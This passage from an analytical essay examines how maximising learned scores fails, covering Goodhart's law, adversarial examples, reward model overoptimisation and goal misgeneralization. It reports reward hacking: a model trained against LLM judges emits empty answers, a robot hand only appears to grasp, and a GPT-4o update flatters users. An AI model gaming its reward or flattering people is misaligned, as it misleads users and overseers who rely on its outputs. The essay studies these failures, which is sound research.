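D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a much larger image network that had first trained on about 300 million pictures. It scored 86.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test, about ten points more than ResNet-50. It gained far more on the stress tests, rising from 19.7% to 55.5% on pixelated pictures and from 25.9% to 52.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. But the underspecification remained. The researchers trained 30 versions of the large network that differed only in the last stage of training, and any two of them disagreed on about 25% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 9% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

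More data helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset grows. Branwen is more optimistic, because large collections contain pictures by many people in many places, and a simple shortcut is unlikely to work for hundreds of categories at once. I think both are right about different kinds of data. A million more photographs of Dietterich's insects, taken one box at a time, would have reinforced the network's use of bubbles, while a few hundred taken in random order might have been enough to stop it.

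Language models take shortcuts as well. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, could often pick the correct side of an argument by checking for the word "not", and its performance fell to chance when researchers removed such clues from the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch and found that the copies' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed. In the table above, retraining the last layer helped less on the two language tasks, both of which used BERT, than on the two image tasks.

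These results are weak evidence about current language models, or about models that handle both pictures and text. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and it learned each task from a single labelled dataset with its own quirks. Today's models can usually do such tasks from an instruction, which avoids the quirks of any one dataset. But developers still train them on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings can contain shortcuts too.

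### Shortcuts when nobody is looking for errors

The difficult pictures came from a new forest or hospital, or from researchers testing the network, not from an optimiser searching for these classifiers' mistakes. The cases are good evidence for the premises about learning, but they don't bear on the claim that a powerful machine would seek out a classifier's errors and fill the world with them. They also don't test the premise about values, because whether a bird is a duck doesn't depend on what people value. The high test scores hid the shortcuts, much as a weak machine's good behaviour hides its error in Yudkowsky's argument, but anyone with the right pictures could expose them.

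Branwen thinks biased data is a smaller danger than a badly chosen reward. A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes when it is used, and people can add those mistakes to its next training set. But if the reward is wrong, a better learner does more harm, because it pursues the wrong thing more effectively.

The recogniser of happiness in Hibbard's 2001 design could learn a shortcut as easily as any other classifier, and hard-wiring it would make the shortcut permanent. If a photo program mistakes snow for wolves, its users can complain and someone can retrain it. But if a machine were rewarded whenever the same classifier detected wolves, it could get a high score by making snow.

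## Distribution shift and optimisation pressure as two separate causes of failure

A wolf detector that responds to snow would give false positives in a snowy valley. This failure comes from distribution shift, because the snow is there regardless of the detector. Optimisation pressure causes the failure when a machine makes snow because it is rewarded for triggering the detector.

*Magical Categories* conflates distribution shift with optimisation pressure. Yudkowsky moves from the tank story to a superintelligence that mass-produces smiles, although only the superintelligence searches for high scores.

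### Two definitions and three cases

Let U(x) be the score a classifier gives to a case x, and let D again be the source of its training and test cases. Under *distribution shift*, new cases come from a distribution other than D, and the process that produces them does not depend on U. Under *optimisation pressure*, someone or something compares many candidates, which may all come from D, and keeps the one with the highest U.

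Suppose a smile recogniser scores some real smiles too low and some grimaces too high. If new photographs arrive at random, both errors matter in proportion to how often they occur. If a machine keeps only the highest-scoring photograph, scoring some smiles too low does little harm because the machine passes over them, but it tends to select grimaces that were scored too high.

Moving a tank detector to a new forest causes distribution shift without optimisation pressure. Its error rate may jump from 5% to 40%, but nobody chose the new photographs for their scores. Optimisation pressure acts alone when a company takes 1,000 ordinary portraits from the same source as the training set and uses the highest-scoring one in an advertisement. A machine that maximises smiles with new technology combines the two, because the technology makes new kinds of object possible and the search selects those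 that the recogniser scores too highly.

### How much of a high score is real

In a simple model of optimisation pressure alone, each candidate's score is U = V + E, where V is its true value to the designers and E is the classifier's error. V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). U is then also normal, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and E contribute equally on average, so the winner's true value averages about 2.3, which is half its average score but far better than the average of 0 for a random candidate.

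Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula. If V has variance a, E has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of a very high score that is true value is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With no covariance, the share is one half when the true value and the error have equal variances, and one fifth when the error has four times the variance of the true value. The share is positive whenever a + c is positive, and under the same condition score and value are positively correlated among ordinary candidates. So if everything is normally distributed, designers can check on ordinary data whether selecting harder will help.

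This reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a glitch that adds 20 points to its score, and that these candidates are otherwise like the rest. The table shows the winner's average true value.

| Candidates compared | Normal errors only | With rare glitches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

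With 100,000 candidates there are about ten glitches, and the search almost always selects one of them. The result is no better than the best of ten ordinary candidates.

In this example every glitch is the same size. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of one larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so that a bigger search keeps finding much bigger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about the average true value of candidates that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average falls back to that of a random candidate, because an enormous score is almost always due to a single huge error and so is almost no evidence about V. If the error has a light enough tail and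 the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

Independence matters as much as the tail. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, V is a standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of V. A score of 10 could come from a mediocre candidate with an error of 9, which is 4.5 standard deviations, or from a candidate that really is 10 standard deviations above average. The first is vastly more likely. As the threshold rises, the average true value settles at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because a better candidate within the error-prone range needs a smaller error to reach the threshold.)

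Selection can even do worse than picking at random. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if errors are normally distributed and vary most among the worst candidates, a large enough search ends up choosing those candidates. This could well happen with a smile recogniser, since its errors are likely to vary most on objects unlike its training photographs, and most of those objects are worthless as smiles.

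Real reward models look better than these examples. Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models, whose scores appeared light-tailed. Gui and colleagues found that the highest-scoring answers were worse than average in only 6 of 65 combinations of model and task, all 6 in code generation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, picking the best of n samples avoids the severe failure that heavy tails can cause in training. These results concern a language model's normal answers, not objects that a machine has designed to score well.

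### Goodhart's law and its variants

These failures are examples of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds. *Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the normal example, where choosing a high score also means choosing a large error. They regard it as unavoidable with any imperfect measure. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone and so gets some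 tall people who play badly. If the team could recruit the tallest people in the world, it might run into the extremal kind, since some of them owe their height to a hormone disorder that makes running difficult.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length and then selects longer answers that are no better. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. For example, an enemy who learned that the tank detector relies on clouds could move tanks only on sunny days.

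The company that picks its highest-scoring portrait faces regressional Goodhart. The molecular smiley-faces are an extremal case, because the recogniser's rule worked on photographs of people but fails on molecules. Wiring people's faces into permanent smiles is a causal case, because it produces the smile without the happiness that normally causes it. The tank detector in its new forest is not a Goodhart case, because nobody used its score to choose or change anything.

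### Why average accuracy says little about the maximum

A test set measures how often a classifier is wrong on typical cases, but a search returns the one case with the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward model's score |
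| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If you draw pairs of different answers at random, this reward model scores the better one higher about 92% of the time. But the answer it scores highest is the worst of the three, so always choosing that answer lowers average acceptability from 0.743 without selection to 0.4.

The more samples a machine searches, the more errors among the highest scores matter. If it picks the highest-scoring of 64 samples, its choice will come from the top 1% of scores about half the time. An error confined to that 1% could therefore affect about half of its choices while changing average accuracy by at most one percentage point. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the score had a ranking accuracy of 83% even though stronger selection reduced true value.

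Strong selection can backfire even when a measure correlates highly with true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If true value is bounded, it first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to its level without selection. They estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive if you keep less than about the top half of the candidates. To keep only the top 1% safely, you would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

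They also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. They ranked the versions by a measure that underestimated how far the user's tastes would shift towards past recommendations, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version it ranked first had a true score of 986, while the best version scored 56,539.

A larger test set helps, but to rule out rare errors by random testing, designers would need to test at least about as many cases as the machine will consider. If an error affects one case in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of including it, and a search through 1,000 random candidates has the same chance of finding it. Testing enough cases is practical for the company with its 1,000 portraits, but not for a machine that compares billions of designs. Such a machine also need not draw its designs from D.

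### When the mistake is also cheap

The molecular smiley-faces took few resources to make, and an example with a fixed supply of resources shows how much that matters. Suppose a recogniser sorts 10,000 kinds of object, and its only mistake is to count a plastic decoy as a smile. A machine gets one point for each smile and has 1,000,000 units of resources. Making a person smile takes 100 units, and making a decoy takes 0.1.

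If the machine spends its whole budget on people, it gets 10,000 points. If it spends everything on decoys, it gets 10 million. At every stage, it loses 0.01 points and gains 10 for each unit it moves from people to decoys, so it never has a reason to keep some units for making people smile. Decoys therefore take the whole budget, even though they make up only 0.01% of the kinds of object.

Making each extra smile worth less than the last would not change the result. The machine counts decoys as smiles, so it would still get the highest total by producing real smiles or decoys, whichever takes fewer resources to make.

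The harm depends more on how much each decoy takes to make than on the size of the error. If each decoy took 200 units, the machine would make none, and the same mistake in the recogniser would do no harm. New technology can therefore make a harmless error disastrous by making something easier to produce.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a related result about values that designers leave out of a machine's objective altogether. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), they showed that omitting some of our preferences can be catastrophic once the machine uses its resources optimally. The machine can take resources from anything that earns no points and use them for something that does.

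### Why one safeguard does not cover both

Distribution shift is the easier of the two problems to measure. The tank detector's owners can photograph the new forest, label 200 of the pictures and estimate the error rate there. If it is too high, they can retrain the detector on pictures from that forest. They can also watch for photographs that look different from those in the training set.

Random samples are much less useful against optimisation pressure, because the dangerous cases are rare until something searches for them. People need to check the highest-scoring candidates, preferably by running a search as strong as the one the machine will run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that designers should test a proxy under the selection pressure it will have to guide, though it notes that not every proxy becomes harmful when a system optimises it harder. Gui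 and colleagues propose limiting the search by capping the number of candidates, but a cap would not help with distribution shift, as when a detector is used in an unfamiliar forest.

When the two causes combine, the usual repair for distribution shift is harder to apply, because the machine's actions determine what the new site will contain and the designers cannot photograph it in advance. They can label the machine's first decoy "not a smile" and retrain, but the machine will then search for the next-easiest thing to produce that the recogniser overrates. Retraining may still work if few such errors remain and each stays harmless long enough for people to notice it.

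### Whether small differences in values are catastrophic

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), argues that an AI's values do not have to match ours exactly. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions by reflecting in different ways, so there is a range of acceptable values. A trained AI's values might fall within that range, or close enough to it. Grace could not think of a slight difference in values that would be disastrous, and doubts that an AI would ruin the future by caring a little more about satisfaction relative to joy than we do.

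She also answers Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, which rests on what happens if one component, such as boredom, is missing entirely. She argues that training on a lot of data rarely leaves out a whole component. Networks that generate faces, for example, do not omit the nose, though generating a typical face is a different task from finding the highest-scoring one.

Even a powerful search loses little value if the machine's scores are close to the true values for every outcome it could bring about. Suppose each score is within ε of the outcome's true value. The machine chooses the outcome with the highest score, and that score is at least the best outcome's true value minus ε. The chosen outcome's true value is at least its own score minus ε, so the choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.04, however powerful the search.

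The recogniser in the decoy example doesn't meet this condition. Its error is small on average because it is wrong about only one kind of object in 10,000, but it is completely wrong about that kind. The errors also add up over a whole outcome, so a world with ten million decoys gets a score of 10 million when its true value is zero. Grace and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether training makes the error small everywhere or only on average. Grace expects the gap to shrink with more data, but the usual guarantees from learning theory cover only the average over D.

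Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a formal argument against optimism. They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. To keep the result above a safety threshold T, the score must carry at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

bits of information about what the designers want. B is roughly the value of a world that such an agent has optimised for an arbitrary goal. For each specific outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face; p is the highest of these chances. With T = 0.5 and B = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers must supply about 4 billion bits, and since a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, they would need at least 4 billion labels.

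But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about a nearly identical one. This rules out generalisation, which Grace's case depends on. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version. In it, outcomes fall into known groups, and the agent generalises perfectly within each group but not between groups. They argue that the agent would still need a huge amount of information, because grouping similar outcomes doesn't necessarily make any group easier to reach than a single outcome.

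I don't think that holds for broad groups. A capable agent may be unable to bring about one exact sequence of events, but it could very probably reach some world in which people go on living much as they do now. If all such worlds were about equally good, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only about 4 bits. The bound is only a minimum, so this wouldn't prove the agent is safe, but it does mean we can't use the theorem to settle the dispute without knowing how well learned values generalise.

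Grace also doubts that companies will want systems that maximise a score so hard. Many useful systems could pursue a goal in familiar ways without searching for strange shortcuts. Marklund and colleagues likewise prove that an agent that optimises even a poor proxy to a limited degree can do better than an uninformed one. In the decoy example, a machine that only told jokes would never test how the recogniser classifies plastic.

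## What maximising a learned concept produces in practice

Grace's confidence that training rarely leaves out a whole component of a concept comes largely from pictures of faces. In her 2022 essay she showed eight portraits from a website that generates people who don't exist. She hadn't selected the best ones, and none was missing a nose, though she did once see a face made of neon green goo. Grace wrote that people make such omissions when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or an adult leaves out boredom when writing down human values.

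### The most face-like picture

Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, was unimpressed. "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human", he replied.

The website's portraits came from the generator of a generative adversarial network. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator scores pictures on how much they look like real photographs. The two train against each other until the discriminator can hardly tell the generator's pictures from photographs. Soares was asking about the picture that would get the highest score from something like the discriminator, but people don't use these systems to find that picture.

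Several people thought this made his question irrelevant, because a generator samples typical faces and doesn't maximise a face score. One of them set all the random inputs of a well-known generator to zero, which gives the most typical face it can make, and got a perfectly normal one. By 2022, diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, were also taking over the job of generating pictures to order. A classifier can steer such a model towards a request y. Roughly speaking, the system then samples each picture x in proportion to

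p(x) × p(y | x)^s

Here p(x) is how typical the picture is, p(y | x) is the classifier's probability that it fits the request, and s sets the weight given to the classifier. At s = 1 the system produces typical pictures of the requested thing. As s grows, the pictures move towards whatever the classifier scores highest. One of Soares's critics conceded that when people use diffusion models to plan actions, giving the score more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

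Soares's defenders answered that someone who wants a really good essay does not want a typical one. A function that scores outcomes is meant for choosing between them, so it has to stay reliable while something searches for high scores. Staying close to typical examples works for faces because the user wants a typical face. One defender predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them. Others pointed out that one bad face in a million does no harm and that people can check a picture of a face at a glance, whereas a plan can look good and still be disastrous.

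Grace's faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated human category from examples without missing an important part. *Magical Categories* gave readers little reason to expect this. But Hibbard's 2001 machine acts to raise its recogniser's score, so Soares asked the right question for that design. Researchers had been collecting evidence on that question for almost a decade.

### Pictures that score too highly

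*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that alterations to a photograph too small for people to see can change a network's answer to almost anything. The paper named the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. The alterations have to be chosen carefully, but they often work on other networks too, even ones with a different number of layers or different training pictures.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks behave roughly like weighted sums. Suppose a simple smile classifier multiplies each of a picture's 65,536 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If you move each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.026. If you instead raise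 every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one, the total goes up by about 6.6. If the classifier turns a total t into a probability by the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), that increase can raise the probability it assigns to a smile from 5% to 97%. Both methods change each pixel by the same amount, but testing the classifier with random noise would not reveal the problem.

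Adversarial examples are made by slightly changing a real photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for high-scoring pictures without that restriction. Their program made random changes to pictures, kept those that a network scored highest, and repeated this for many generations. One of the networks classified handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. In fewer than 50 generations, the program found pictures that this network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that no person would recognise as digits.

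A larger network, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. When the program changed pixels one by one, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of them. When the program built its pictures from regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

The winning patterns shared features with the objects they were classified as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the score slightly. Nguyen and colleagues explained that a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one category from the others, so the search needs to produce only those features, not the whole object. Of these experiments, this one comes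 closest to producing molecular smiley-faces.

It also tests whether labelling the bad cases and training again fixes the problem, as Hibbard's defenders might suggest. The researchers put the fooling pictures in a new category and retrained both networks. For the digit network this didn't help, even after 15 rounds, when fooling pictures made up a quarter of the training set. For the ImageNet network, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new category, because people had made them with the same pattern-building method. It had learned to spot the method, a shortcut that might not help against a search that makes its pictures some other way.

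The problem has persisted since these networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations, and concludes that most convolutional networks are vulnerable to small adversarial changes to their inputs.

### Classifiers whose favourite pictures look right

Engineers can train a classifier to withstand small changes. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y), which measures how wrong the classifier is about a picture x with label y. *Adversarial training* instead minimises the average of

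max L(x + δ, y), over all δ in Δ

where Δ is a set of small changes to the picture. In practice, a search looks for the small change that does the most damage, and the network then trains on the damaged picture. A network trained this way can't rely on details too faint for people to see.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues then did almost exactly what Soares later asked for in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, started from a blurry random picture and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score of a chosen category. This produced varied, recognisable pictures of that category. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes that the same procedure with an ordinary classifier makes changes that are invisible or meaningless to people.

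The search could change a picture about 13 times as much as the network had been trained to withstand. In another test, with nine broad categories such as dogs and birds, the limit was about 86 times as much, and the pictures still resembled their targets.

The robust network classified only 45% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. An engineer choosing between them by test score would therefore have picked the ResNet-50, whose maxima are meaningless.

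This is the best evidence against the idea that the highest-scoring example of a learned concept must look alien, but it has limits. On a standard measure of picture quality that relies on another classifier's confidence, the pictures scored 259, better than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. On a measure that compares a whole set of pictures with real photographs, where lower is better, they did much worse, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues say the first score is probably high because their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which other classifiers also label with high confidence.

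Adversarial training also doesn't ensure that a network learns the right concept. One network, trained with a different definition of a small change to tell horses from zebras, apparently came to associate horses with blue sky. Using it to turn a zebra into a horse then didn't work as expected. A blue sky is large and easy to see, so this kind of training doesn't discourage a network from relying on it.

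The result also depends on the method of search. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produces varied, recognisable pictures without any adversarial training, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The method adjusts a picture at many resolutions at once, which makes the fine-grained noise of an adversarial example harder to reach. CLIP evidently contains a lot of information about what things look like, but a less restricted search of the same model can produce pictures that don't reflect it.

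So Soares's challenge has a partial answer. A picture that nearly maximises a score can look right if engineers have chosen the training or the search to make it so. But even if a smile recogniser scores a perfect portrait of a smiling woman highest, a powerful machine maximising that score has an incentive to print portraits rather than make people smile.

### Reward models as a version of Hibbard's design

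Developers of chatbots maximise learned scores routinely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual assumption is that if two answers score r₁ and r₂, people will prefer the one that scores r₁ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. The developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

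These are Hibbard's two steps from 2001, with important differences. The raters judge answers, whereas Hibbard's machines were to watch people for signs of happiness. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, as in his 2004 revision. They also limit how hard they optimise. Developers usually use the reward model during training, so the finished chatbot doesn't search for the highest-scoring answer each time someone asks a question.

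There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To compare amounts of optimisation, researchers measure how far the new distribution of answers, π, has moved from the original one, π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

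KL = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### The point where the true score falls

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as this number grows. Checking the true quality of so many answers would take an enormous number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated the answers it preferred as truly better. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

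The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The initial model's average score counts as zero, and α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

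| Answers compared (n) | KL | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the damage builds up slowly. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the fitted gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

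Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their scores remained more reliable under optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and the researchers warned that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

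Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, hoping to keep the scores reliable. In this experiment, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

Retraining the reward model looks more promising. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal stages and train a fresh reward model for each, the predicted gold score is

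R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Each stage can then add as much true score as the first. This quantifies what Hibbard gained by letting the recogniser keep learning. But Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it, and they assumed that α and β stay the same at every stage, which can't hold for ever. The formula also assumes that the labels are correct. In an earlier experiment that they mention, people trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to look as if it were grasping one, and more labels from the same viewpoint would not have fixed the problem.

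### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach on new questions when choosing among up to 8,192 answers per question.

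That peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which is very slow. They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model,

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1 and K is not the constraint, 500 times as much data raises the limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The lesson for developers is that the amount of optimisation they can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the data.

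The curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak when the labels were clean, and about 95% when a third of them were wrong. The explanation for the curve is less well supported, because the simplified model, like the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues, rules out generalisation, while the real proxies were used on new questions and could do well only by generalising. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find each peak, so developers without a gold model have to guess when to stop.

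Neither study used human raters, and both mostly chose among answers that a language model would give anyway. Overoptimisation in this setting usually means a smaller improvement. Gui and colleagues rarely found that the highest-scoring answers were worse than average.

Reinforcement learning can go further, because it can turn an answer the model almost never gave into its usual one. Developers often ask a language model to judge whether an answer matches the correct one, and use its verdict as the reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, reports that many such judges, including leading commercial models, sometimes accepted answers with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase that promised careful reasoning. In one training run, the model being trained stopped trying to solve the problems and produced only openings of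 this kind.

These judges were capable language models that could have told an empty answer from a solution if asked directly. Adding empty answers to a judge's training data as negative examples made it reject nearly all the empty answers the researchers tried. As with the fooling pictures, this repair is only known to work on the kinds of failure people had already found.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

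On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

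OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect that it has become too flattering, because users may like the flattery.

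The GPT-4o update is a mild, real case of what Yudkowsky expected from Hibbard's 2004 design, a machine that gets people to agree with it without making them happy. It resembles the permanently wired smiles more than the molecular smiley-faces, because the feedback buttons recorded users' approval correctly. The mistake was to treat approval as a sign that an answer was good for them, so a more accurate model of who presses which button would not have helped.

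OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because the flattery was blatant and people complained publicly. If the update had made ChatGPT only a little more agreeable, users might have kept pressing the thumbs-up button.

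## Goal misgeneralization and how the 2008 argument differs from it

The GPT-4o update went wrong because OpenAI rewarded approval, which wasn't quite what it wanted. In *goal misgeneralization*, by contrast, the training feedback is correct, but the system still learns a goal other than the intended one and pursues it competently in new situations. The smiling-faces argument has a lot in common with goal misgeneralization, but the two place the error in different parts of the system.

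### The coin at the end of the level

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the ordinary game the coin is always at the far right. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels until it reliably got the coin. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

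The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But during training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it pursued.

According to Koch and colleagues, an agent's goal has misgeneralized if, in a new kind of situation, it earns little of the reward used in training because it acts capably in a way that fits some other reward. This definition excludes failures of competence, such as falling into a pit or getting stuck. It also excludes cases where designers specify the wrong reward, because the system then scores highly for doing something they didn't want. The CoinRun agent also did something its designers didn't want, but it scored badly on the reward that had trained it.

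The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without the coin. As the share rose, agents missed the coin less often, and 2% was enough to prevent most of these failures.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment but varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. The original agent scored almost the same with an invisible coin as with a visible one, so the coins it did collect were evidently ones that happened to be in its way.

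### A guide that leads the wrong way

The name "goal misgeneralization" comes from Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, and Koch's team adopted it for the final version of their paper in 2022. One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent, already built by another team, that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't given in advance. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a guide often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

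Shah's team replaced the guide with one that went in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though it could observe each penalty as it arrived, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Getting stuck lowered its score only slightly, whereas the agent that could still navigate collected one penalty after another.

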